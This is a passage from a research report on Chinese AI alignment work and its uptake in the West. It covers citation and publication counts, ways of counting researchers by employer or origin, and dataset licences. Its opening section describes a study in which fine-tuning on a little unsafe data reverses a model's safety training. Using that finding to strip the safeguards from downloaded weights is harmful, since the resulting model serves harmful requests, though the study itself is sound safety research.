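In the second work, *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the testable claim that an aligned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, the main training run. They call this elasticity, and it happens only when someone trains the model further. The paper won a best paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

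Their theory uses the link between prediction and compression. A compression program saves space by giving likely text a short code, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$ and a small alignment dataset $\mathcal{D}_2$, and a developer then adds a little new data. The model now fits both datasets slightly worse, by amounts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The theory predicts that, up to a constant factor,

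$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta_2$$

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper's analogy is a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further.

The proof describes a model trained on all the data together, but developers pretrain, then align, then fine-tune. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the authors call their main theoretical limitation. The support for elasticity therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

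In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned a base model and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained the last copy on the first copy's answers, which moves it back towards pretraining, and the first copy on the last copy's answers. A lower training loss means the model learned the answers more easily.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B, backwards | Llama 2 7B, forwards | Llama 3 8B, backwards | Llama 3 8B, forwards |
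|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.234 | 0.259 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.201 | 0.254 | 0.239 | 0.290 |
| BeaverTails | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.228 | 0.271 |

Going backwards was easier in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies, though the smallest gap was 0.0002. However, the two directions use different texts. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, the backwards loss would be lower even without any pull towards pretraining.

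The second experiment is closer to the practical worry. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the results with Safe RLHF's cost model. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off. The pattern was the same when positive and negative film reviews replaced the safe and unsafe answers. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

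If this holds for much larger models, anyone who can download a model's weights could undo its safety training with little data, and more safety training of the same kind would not prevent it. The evidence comes from models of at most 13 billion parameters and does not cover any model's whole training.

Two papers from 2026 extend this idea. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* applies elasticity to individual training examples, proposing that those furthest from what the aligned model would have said do the most to return it to its pre-alignment behavior.

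*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is more critical. It describes an experiment in which a model was trained on positive film reviews, and the training was then reversed until the model's behaviour had returned to its starting point. If the model had gone back to its pretrained state, positive reviews should have been no more predictable to it than before. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −3.000 before any training. After reversal, it was −2.893 for the model trained least on positive reviews and −2.874 for the one trained most, so tokens were on average about 11 to 13 percent more likely than at the start. A model can apparently return to its old behaviour while keeping a trace of what it learned in between. The paper calls its results compatible with elasticity but concludes that a pull towards pretraining alone cannot explain them.

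None of the five company papers cites *Language Models Resist Alignment* either. Google DeepMind's list includes a paper on the same weakness by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind, who argue that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The Peking team also cites it. Google DeepMind's researchers had closely related work from their own colleagues, so the omission is not a sign that they rejected the Peking result.

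### The International AI Safety Report

Few frontier-company papers have authors at Chinese institutions, which might affect what they cite. By contrast, China nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises research on AI risks for governments. Two of the report's senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua. Its writers included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who also co-authored the Peking-led survey.

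At least two of references 62 to 153 appear to come from the four universities: a Shanghai Jiao Tong paper on copying the abilities of OpenAI's o1 model and a Fudan survey of AI agents. That is about 2 percent, close to the companies' 2.8 percent. Neither work is mainly about alignment, and the references in this range are mostly about how models work and what they can do, so they are weak evidence of how often the report cites Chinese safety research. In this range, the Chinese contributors do not seem to have brought in many more references to the four universities.

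## Publication and citation counts by country and university

Frontier companies may cite few papers from the four Chinese universities simply because these universities produce a small part of the research. One way to check this is to count articles by country and university. Existing counts cover tens of thousands of articles, but the largest is based on a definition of AI safety that is much broader than alignment.

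### Articles and citations, 2019 to 2024

The country counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University. ETO trained a classifier to identify AI safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of publications. It counts an article for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there. For 2019 to 2024, it lists 11,829 articles for the US, 6,772 for China and 2,588 for Germany, which ranks third.

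Between 2019 and 2024, yearly output grew by 66 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China. If growth was steady, US authors published about 1,500 articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, while Chinese authors published about 460 and 2,100. China had therefore probably almost caught up by 2024, although its six-year total is little more than half the American one.

The percentages in the table, calculated from ETO's figures, give the share of each country's or institution's articles that reached the top-cited tenth.

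| Authors from | Articles | Citations per article | Articles in the top-cited tenth | Citations per top-cited article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 (14%) | 235.3 |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 (14%) | 171.8 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 126 (20%) | 365.7 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 145 (25%) | 162.9 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 (17%) | 211.3 |
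| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 | 93 (21%) | 246.1 |

Some of the gap between 48.1 and 35.5 citations per article reflects the articles' age rather than their quality. If output grew steadily, more than half of the Chinese articles would date from 2023 and 2024, compared with about 40 percent of the American ones, and newer articles have had less time to collect citations. ETO avoids this problem in its list of the top-cited tenth of articles by selecting them separately for each publication year. The two countries are almost equal by that measure, with 13.9 percent of US articles and 13.5 percent of Chinese ones in the top tenth.

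China's result in AI safety is better than what researchers have found for AI as a whole. In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that China published more AI papers than the US but lagged on measures of quality. One of their measures divides a country's number of highly cited papers by the number expected from its total output. Applied to ETO's figures for AI safety, it gives 1.39 for the US and 1.35 for China.

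Tsinghua has more articles in the top-cited tenth than any other organisation, but they average less than half as many citations as Carnegie Mellon's. These top articles account for nearly all of the difference in average citations between the two universities. Outside the top tenth, Carnegie Mellon's articles average about 24 citations and Tsinghua's about 22. A few famous papers can greatly raise an average, since a single article with 10,000 citations would add 79 to Carnegie Mellon's average of 365.7. Tsinghua therefore seems to produce well-cited work at least as consistently, while Carnegie Mellon has contributed to more of the papers that nearly everyone cites.

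ETO's figures also give a baseline for how often frontier companies might be expected to cite the four universities. Tsinghua has about 1 percent of all articles. Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are not among the top ten organisations, so each has at most 326 articles, and the four together have at most 2.8 percent. Their share of the references in the five company papers was similar, at between 1.1 and 2.8 percent. The four have between 2.6 and 6.6 percent of top-cited articles, so the companies may cite them somewhat less than their best work would justify. The comparison is rough, because ETO counts any author's affiliation while the company sample counted only the first author's, but it gives no sign that the companies avoid Chinese work.

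### How broad the definition is

*Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO's release for 2018 to 2023, calls its definition of AI safety very broad and warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles that do not belong. *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO's release for 2017 to 2022, covers themes including data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. Much of the work on these subjects is unrelated to training chat models on preferences.

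The definition behind these counts is so broad that they are a poor guide to who leads in alignment. In the list of companies with the most articles from 2019 to 2024, the German engineering company Robert Bosch is eighth, with 93, and China's Baidu is tenth, with 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, although they developed much of what the Chinese alignment groups built on.

ETO includes only articles with an English title and abstract. This lowers China's total by an unknown amount, but it matters less for uptake, since few Western researchers could read an article published only in Chinese. It may matter more for comparisons of quality, because if Chinese researchers publish their strongest work in English, including the missing articles would lower the share of Chinese articles that rank in the top-cited tenth.

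Under ETO's method, a joint paper adds to both countries' totals. *Alignment for Honesty*, which has authors at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Carnegie Mellon, would count once for China and once for the US. Min and colleagues instead put joint papers in a separate group and leave them out of the comparison between the two countries. They note that joint papers attract more citations than either country's own work, which means ETO's method raises both countries' citation averages.

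### Why the US share fell by half

ETO has released its figures three times, and the US share is much lower each time. The last column shows the number of US articles divided by the number of Chinese ones.

| Years covered | Total articles | US share | Chinese share | US share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited | US articles per Chinese article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% | 3.3 |
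| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% | 2.5 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% | 1.7 |

Faster growth elsewhere can explain only part of the fall in the US share. Output did grow faster in most of the leading countries, including India, where it rose almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024. But the number of US articles also fell, from about 13,500 (30 percent of 45,000) to 11,829 in the latest release. Each release drops the oldest year and adds a new one. The latest replaced 2018 with 2024, a year in which US authors almost certainly published more, so the number should have risen.

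ETO must therefore have changed something in the data, such as which articles it includes or how many authors it can place in a country. None of the three releases explains the fall. In the second, ETO wrote that US authors had slipped only "a couple percentage points relative to European authors" among top-cited articles, although the published US share had dropped from 58 to 44 percent while Europe's rose from 15 to 17. ETO may have recalculated the older figures before making that comparison.

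Missing affiliations are a likely cause. According to all three releases, some articles lack information about where their authors work. These articles count toward the total but not toward any country, so a growing number of them would lower every country's share. This would also explain why China's share stayed at 12 percent while its output grew so quickly.

The ratio in the last column is more reliable than the shares, because missing affiliations affect it only if they are more common for one country than the other. It fell from 3.3 to 1.7. Some of that fall could still come from changes in the data, but much of it is probably real, because Chinese output grew so much faster. The drop from 40 percent in the first release to 21 percent in the third is not a sound measure of American decline, because the two figures come from different datasets.

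### Concordia AI's narrower count

Concordia AI, which counts only Chinese work on frontier AI safety, released new figures and an interactive website in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia found 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, which belongs to none of the four universities, co-authored about one paper in ten.

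In the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted such a paper only if it had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", a stricter test than ETO's minimum of one author. The paper also had to study large models or AI for scientific research, which excluded many safety papers on smaller models. Concordia AI included preprints but left out work on security topics such as protecting model weights from theft. To qualify as a key group, a group needed at least one researcher who had been among the last two or three authors on three or more of these papers.

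Under these rules, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month in the six months before its May 2024 edition. ETO's growth rates imply about 175 Chinese articles a month in 2024, so the narrower definition seems to cover less than a tenth of them.

If the counting rules stayed the same, Chinese frontier safety research almost quadrupled in about two years, from 15 papers a month to 57. The exact growth is uncertain because the first figure is a six-month average and the second covers only April 2026. That month may have been unusually busy, since researchers often release papers around conference deadlines. The number of key groups rose from 11 to 28, partly because more groups reach the fixed threshold of three papers when everyone publishes more.

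The 20 university groups did not necessarily write 20 out of every 28 papers, because some groups may publish more than others. EconoTimes cites a possible reason why universities dominate the list. Nick Corvino argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that China's funding system and nonprofit rules favour established institutions and leave independent safety researchers with almost no money.

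Concordia AI's count shows that Western labs have far more Chinese safety research to draw on than they did in 2024. There is no American count that uses the same rules, so China's share of frontier safety research cannot be calculated from it. ETO's figure of 12 percent covers a broader field, and China's share of frontier safety research could be much larger or smaller.

### Citations between the US and China

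An article's citation total does not show who cited it. Two 2026 studies track citations between countries, but one covers all AI research and the other all of science. Alignment is a tiny part of both, so they are only indirect evidence about citations of alignment research.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and later papers that cite them. Since 2008, the US and China have exchanged more citations than any other two countries, and the number has kept rising. But one would expect this of the two largest producers of AI research, even if their researchers had no particular interest in each other's work.

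To separate interest from size, the researchers compared the real citations with random ones, a baseline that statisticians call a null model. One way to build this baseline is to swap citations between papers. For example, if a Chinese paper cites an American one and a French paper cites a Japanese one, after the swap the Chinese paper cites the Japanese one and the French paper cites the American one. After many swaps, each country still gives and receives as many citations as before, but who cites whom is random.

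Gallo and colleagues used swapping as a check. Their main null model keeps each country's total citations, and the number of countries it exchanges them with, correct only on average. They generated 500 random networks for each year and scored every pair of countries:

$$z = \frac{w - \mathbb{E}[w]}{\sigma[w]}$$

Here $w$ is the actual number of citations between the two countries, $\mathbb{E}[w]$ is the average number in the random networks, and $\sigma[w]$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies across those networks. In a hypothetical example, if two countries exchange 8,000 citations in a year when the random average and standard deviation are both 10,000, the score is −0.2. If they exchange 14,000 some years later, when the random average and standard deviation have both risen to 20,000, the score falls to −0.3. Their link has become weaker for their size,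 even though they cite each other more than before.

Between 2000 and 2021, US and Chinese papers cited each other less than chance would predict, and the rate relative to chance kept falling. Coauthorship between the two countries followed a similar pattern.

The formula for the main null model implies that, for two countries with very many citations, the standard deviation is about as large as the average. The score could then barely drop below −1 even if the two countries never cited each other. A small negative score can therefore reflect a large shortfall in citations. When Gallo and colleagues corrected for this extra variation, the divergence between the US and China became more pronounced. The swapping method also supported their main findings.

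Politics may not be the main cause, because most of the largest producers of AI research are moving apart from one another by this measure, including the largest in the European Union, which have no comparable rivalry. Britain and Germany have moved closer to the US and further from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands and Canada have moved closer to both.

Because the score adds up citations in both directions, it cannot show which country cites the other more. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, measured each direction separately. They recorded citations between cities, using 39.35 million publications from 2000 to 2022 across all sciences and 95 countries. Their baseline is a statistical model that accounts for how much each city publishes, how far apart the cities are, and how strongly each city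 attracts links in general. The difference from this baseline measures one country's preference for citing another.

American papers had almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, while Chinese papers had a much stronger tendency to cite American work. The pattern was similar across broad fields of science. Other countries also cited China less than the model predicted and the US more, though the shortfall for China shrank over time. Distance strongly affected who wrote papers together but had almost no effect on international citations, so it does not explain these differences.

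Wu and colleagues call this a bias, which they define as an unjustified direct effect of the country. Whether the effect is unjustified depends on how well the model accounts for the quality and relevance of the papers, which is hard to check. They also followed 8,179 researchers who had moved abroad once and compared them with similar researchers who had not moved. Movers soon wrote most of their papers with colleagues in the new country, but the countries that cited them changed only slightly. This suggests that an author's address alone has a limited effect on citations. But the most common countries of origin were the US, Britain, Germany, Canada and Italy, so the result may not hold for researchers who leave China.

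Together, the two studies make it likely that the weak citation link in AI research comes mainly from Americans citing few Chinese papers. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues did not publish a separate result for AI. Alignment could be an exception within AI, because its Chinese groups write in English and release free datasets that Western researchers have good reason to use.

Tsinghua averages 162.9 citations per top-cited article, but a good part of that number probably comes from other Chinese authors, because researchers in both countries strongly prefer to cite work from their own country. Even a citation from a Western lab would not prove that the lab used the research.

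Influence can also show up in the choice of research topics. Min and colleagues found that by 2018, China's AI research topics no longer lagged behind American ones. But a national average can miss what happens in a small, young field like alignment, where a lag was still visible in 2023, when Safe RLHF, UltraFeedback and Math-Shepherd each followed a Western paper on the same problem.

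## Counting by employer or by origin

ETO counts publications by the countries where their authors work. Many researchers at American companies and universities earned their first degrees in China, so counting the same papers by authors' origin can give very different results.

### One paper counted three ways

Whole counting gives a country one full credit for a paper if at least one author works there. Fractional counting splits a single credit equally among the authors and adds up the pieces for each country. Origin counting can split the credit in the same way, but it assigns authors to the country where they grew up or first studied. If a paper has $N$ authors, of whom $n_c$ work in country $c$ and $o_c$ come from it, the country gets

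$$\text{whole} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n_c \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{fractional} = \frac{n_c}{N} \qquad \text{origin} = \frac{o_c}{N}$$

Suppose a paper has five authors. Two studied in China and work in Beijing, two studied in China and work in California, and one is British and works in London.

| Method | China | United States | Britain | China's share of the credit |
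|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, by employer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Fractional, by employer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Fractional, by origin | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

Under whole counting, a paper shared by China, the United States and Britain produces three credits, one for each country. China's share is a third if one divides by credits but 100 percent if one divides by papers, and the same is true for the other two countries. Poleg uses the share of papers in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* and warns that the figures for the United States and China need not add up to 100 percent.

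The methods also give different results for real papers. RePO, the variant of Safe RLHF that penalises each unsafe answer, has six authors in China and one in the United States. Whole counting credits the two countries equally, while fractional counting gives the United States one-seventh of the credit. Concordia AI's rule is based only on the last two or three authors, so it would make the invented paper American if the two Californians came last.

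If one of the group's researchers in California moved to Shanghai before its next paper, China's fractional share would rise from 40 to 60 percent by employer but stay at 80 percent by origin. Researchers returning to China therefore don't change an origin count, and an employer count doesn't distinguish them from researchers who never left.

Even an employer's country can depend on how it is defined. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) classified employers by headquarters, so it counted Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing as American. China's share also depends on whether Hong Kong is included. According to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), Hong Kong accounted for 7.7 percent of the papers at ICLR 2026, enough to lift China's share above half.

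### Where Chinese-educated researchers work

The best data on origin comes from samples of authors at the NeurIPS conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, sampled them in 2019 and 2022 and defined origin as the country of an author's undergraduate degree. The Carnegie Endowment continued the series, and its *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers about 40 percent of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference.

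| Conference | Works in China | Works in the US | First degree in China | First degree in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 11% | 59% | 29% | 20% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 27% | 46% | 47% | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 41% | 34% | 57% | 13% |

In 2019, China's share by origin was more than 2.5 times its share by employer. By 2025 the ratio had fallen to 1.4 because more researchers were staying in China. The choice of method still matters a great deal for the United States, where 34 percent of the 2025 authors worked but only 13 percent earned their first degree.

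The first sample had only 675 researchers. The 2025 sample has 10,280, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Random error is therefore no longer a serious concern, but misclassification might be, because Carnegie used AI tools to process so many authors. The older figures are also not fully settled, since *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), another Carnegie publication, gives the US share for 2022 as 42 percent instead of 46.

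The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors, and found that 51 percent of the authors had a first degree from China and 37 percent worked there. Both figures are lower than Carnegie's, perhaps because the two studies treated authors with missing information differently. But the studies agree closely on the share of researchers with a first degree from China who now work there, which is 68 percent in one and 69 percent in the other, up from 57 or 58 percent in 2022.

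NeurIPS is a biased sample of the field. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many leading American researchers work for secretive companies that publish less. The lack of company papers is probably a bigger problem for alignment, because OpenAI and Anthropic do so much of the work. None of these studies gives separate figures for alignment researchers.

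### How many stay in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. With only 100 people in the sample, the true share of this group who stayed at American institutions could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent.

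This result is consistent with Carnegie's finding that 69 percent of Chinese-educated researchers now work in China. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked people who had already settled in American institutions by 2019, while Carnegie counted everyone with a first degree from China at a single point in time, and many of them never left. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, about three-fifths of the Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS 2025 also did their further studies in China.

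The share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in the United States has fallen sharply from about 56 percent in 2019, the figure given in MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). Later shares can be estimated from the make-up of the American workforce. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that in 2022, 38 percent of top researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities. They made up about 18 percent of all NeurIPS authors, or about 38 percent of the Chinese-educated ones. Carnegie found that by 2025 the Chinese-educated share of the American workforce had risen by four points, but the United States employed far fewer of the NeurIPS authors overall, so the same calculation gives about 25 percent.

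The number of Chinese-educated researchers in the United States probably still grew, because NeurIPS more than doubled in size. It accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and 5,823 in 2025. American institutions can therefore depend more on Chinese-educated researchers while attracting a smaller share of them.

Carnegie also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures appear to be the number of people in the sample who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, so they add up moves over whole careers, not during one year. For every American-educated researcher in China, there were 30 Chinese-educated ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

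CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a finding, based on data through 2018, that nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. For all science and engineering, the five-year stay rate has since fallen from over 90 percent to about 83 percent, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026). Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, The Economist found that the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

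### The DeepSeek authors

Studies of one company can follow careers in more detail. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year.

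Their 2026 update from the Hoover Institution adds two later papers. In it, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

The data on American careers in these studies is less reliable. OpenAlex builds its profiles from publication records and can merge two people with the same name. The 2025 list of American affiliations includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre, Pfizer and a fuel-cell company, all unlikely employers of language-model researchers. It also shows Peiyi Wang moving to the United States and staying there, currently at Boston College. But the Peiyi Wang who co-wrote the Math-Shepherd and R1 papers came from Peking University, so the Boston affiliation probably belongs to somebody else.

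Mistakenly merging two people's profiles would mostly add foreign experience that DeepSeek's authors never had. The finding that more than half of them never left China is therefore probably sound, and the true share may be higher. The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. The finding that DeepSeek's authors with American ties were its most accomplished group needs more caution, because a merged profile also combines two people's citations, which could produce part of that result.

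### What a career looks like in each count

Yaodong Yang, who leads the Safe RLHF team, earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, then went to London for graduate study and a first academic post. Peking University lists national funding for returning scholars among Yang's awards. Counting by either employer or origin would credit Yang's share of Safe RLHF to China and leave out the years in London. MacroPolo tracked graduate schools separately for this reason.

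Tianyi Qiu, second author of the Peking-led survey *AI Alignment*, later worked at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and held an Anthropic fellowship. Counting by employer would credit Qiu's share of a paper written at Berkeley to the United States, while counting by origin would credit it to China. If that paper cited the survey, the citation would also be counted as a Western group citing Peking research, even though Qiu would be citing their own earlier work. Tests of uptake should exclude such cases, as they do joint papers.

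*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* is a similar case. Its first author, Lifan Yuan of the University of Illinois, had already co-written UltraFeedback with the Tsinghua group. Counting by employer would show an American university and a Chinese one working on the same idea, but not that the collaboration continued an existing one.

Whether a paper or researcher counts as Chinese depends on the definition. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and co-wrote the paper on residual networks, a design now found in most large AI models, at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. The paper is Chinese if counted by the lab's location but American if counted by the company's headquarters. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, according to the same report. Li's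 first degree was from Princeton, so Li would count as American by first degree but Chinese by childhood.

Counting the researchers on the main Western alignment papers who first studied in China is harder, because the papers list employers but not degrees, and a Chinese name does not show where someone studied. The closest figure comes from The Economist, which found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That total includes designers, marketers and managers, and it counts any degree, not only the first. It shows that a frontier company employs many people trained in China, but not how many work on alignment.

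### What the counts can answer

An employer count shows which institutions produce research, so it is the right basis for asking whether Western labs use data or methods from Peking or Tsinghua. An origin count shows where researchers were trained, which helps explain whom a lab can hire and whom its staff already know.

Counting by employer or by origin does not show where an idea arose. OmegaPRM counts as Google's by employer, but neither that nor its authors' birthplaces would show that it drew on Math-Shepherd. Tracing an idea requires reading the paper to see which earlier work it credits.

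### Objections to counting by origin

Surnames are poor evidence of where an author comes from. For its 2019 study, MacroPolo looked up a random sample of 69 of the 1,087 NeurIPS authors with Chinese surnames. From this sample it estimated that 955 of the 1,087 were born in China, so a count based on surnames would have been wrong for about one in eight. People with Chinese surnames may come from Singapore, Taiwan or Malaysia, or from families that have lived in the United States for generations.

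Education records are a better guide to origin than names, but they are often incomplete. MacroPolo usually went by undergraduate degree, so it could count someone born in China who went to college in America as American. It also left out some authors at Chinese institutions because it could not find their first degrees. Both problems lower the Chinese total. Small samples further weaken detailed claims. For example, MacroPolo's figure that 78 percent of Chinese-born researchers stayed in the United States after graduate school there was based on 11 people out of 14.

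A more serious objection is that counting researchers by origin encourages suspicion of individuals. Discussion can quickly shift from employers to ethnicity. The Star reported that after the ICLR figures came out, one entrepreneur suggested on social media, partly in jest, adding "the many Chinese-American researchers" to China's total. Some of those researchers have never lived in China, and those working at American institutions are already included in the American total.

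Such suspicion has affected researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang describe US indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation, and searches of researchers' devices by customs officials. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt racially profiled by the US government. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a separate survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, in which 72 percent felt unsafe as academics and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

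Research can add to the risk. In the first DeepSeek study, Zegart and Johnston name many individuals and publish their supposed movements between countries. They also describe cases of people returning to China as "strategic knowledge-transfer mechanisms", although they admit that affiliation data cannot reveal anyone's intentions. An affiliation error does little damage in a national total, but it could affect a named person's visa or job.

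### The case for keeping them

Employer counts, however, do not show where researchers came from. In 2019, the United States had more than five times China's share of top AI researchers by employer, but more than a quarter of those working there had first studied in China. MacroPolo estimated in 2020 that the United States would lose 29 percent of its top researchers if everyone who came from China had to leave. Matt Sheehan, who worked on both studies, said that American AI was "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent" (The Star, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025).

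The Quincy Institute points out that even researchers who later returned to China spent years producing papers and patents at American institutions. Yang Zhilin, for example, went from Tsinghua to Carnegie Mellon for a doctorate and was the lead author of widely cited papers there. In 2023 Yang returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American startups now build on. Sheehan and Zhuang cite Yang's career to argue that the Chinese and American research communities are still closely connected.

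There is some evidence that people who move take knowledge with them. The working paper that Stanford SCCEI summarises followed scientists in chemistry, physics and the life sciences from 2003 to 2022. When scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad first worked with a returnee, a citation-based measure of their work's quality rose by about 8 percent that year and by about 15 percent three years later. Because these scientists already had international contacts, the gain probably came partly from something else the returnees brought. The study inferred ethnicity from names, which could misclassify some people, and it did not cover AI.

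A study can get the benefits of origin counts without guessing from surnames or naming individuals. It can take first degrees from published CVs, report people with missing records as unknown, and release only totals. Politicians could still misuse an accurate total, but the study would avoid publishing errors about particular people.

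## Licences, restrictions and direct contact

Anyone can download BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, but licences and contracts limit what a company may do with them. The US government has also made it harder for American researchers to work with Chinese universities, though none of its measures forbids reading a published paper or using a public dataset.

### Dataset licences and model-output terms

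| Dataset | Licence of the data | Commercial use | Source of the answers or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Alpaca-7B, which learned from OpenAI text |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Alpaca models built on Meta's Llama |
| UltraFeedback | MIT | Yes | 17 models, with scores from GPT-4 |

The BeaverTails GitHub repository carries the Apache 2.0 licence, as Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* records. This licence allows commercial use, but it covers the code in the repository, not the data.

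Even a permissive licence may not make a dataset free to use, because a publisher can only give away its own rights. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude. UltraFeedback contains many judgements by GPT-4, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's terms bind someone who only downloads the dataset, since that person may never have agreed to them. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Meta's terms matter too, because the Llama 2 licence did not let people use the model's output to improve other companies' language models.

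Legal concerns are known to have reduced reuse in two cases: NVIDIA avoided BeaverTails, and Ai2 dropped UltraFeedback's ShareGPT prompts from Tülu 3. Ai2's concern about users' consent would have applied equally to an American dataset.

The fact that UltraFeedback has been reused more than the Peking datasets is also consistent with their licences. Even a nonprofit such as Ai2 has a reason to avoid data licensed only for non-commercial use if it wants companies to be able to use its models. But the datasets also differ in purpose. Every chat model needs the general helpfulness that UltraFeedback is used to train, whereas guard-model developers had other sources of safety data.

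### US measures and their reach

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Effect on papers and public datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Section 1286 list | Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and one Tsinghua centre | No Pentagon money for joint research; reuse unaffected |
| National Science Foundation ban | Institutions on any of 12 US lists | No foundation money for joint research; reuse unaffected |
| Proposed White House rule | Probably all Chinese universities | No federal money for joint research; reuse unaffected |
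| Commerce Department's Entity List | Buyers of US goods and technology | None, because export rules exempt published research |
| NeurIPS conference rule | People and institutions under full US sanctions | The conference rejects their papers |
| Anthropic's customer limits | Chinese-controlled companies | None; products only |
| Distillation accusations | Six Chinese AI companies | None; products only |
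| House chairmen's report | Users of Chinese open-weight models | None; products only |

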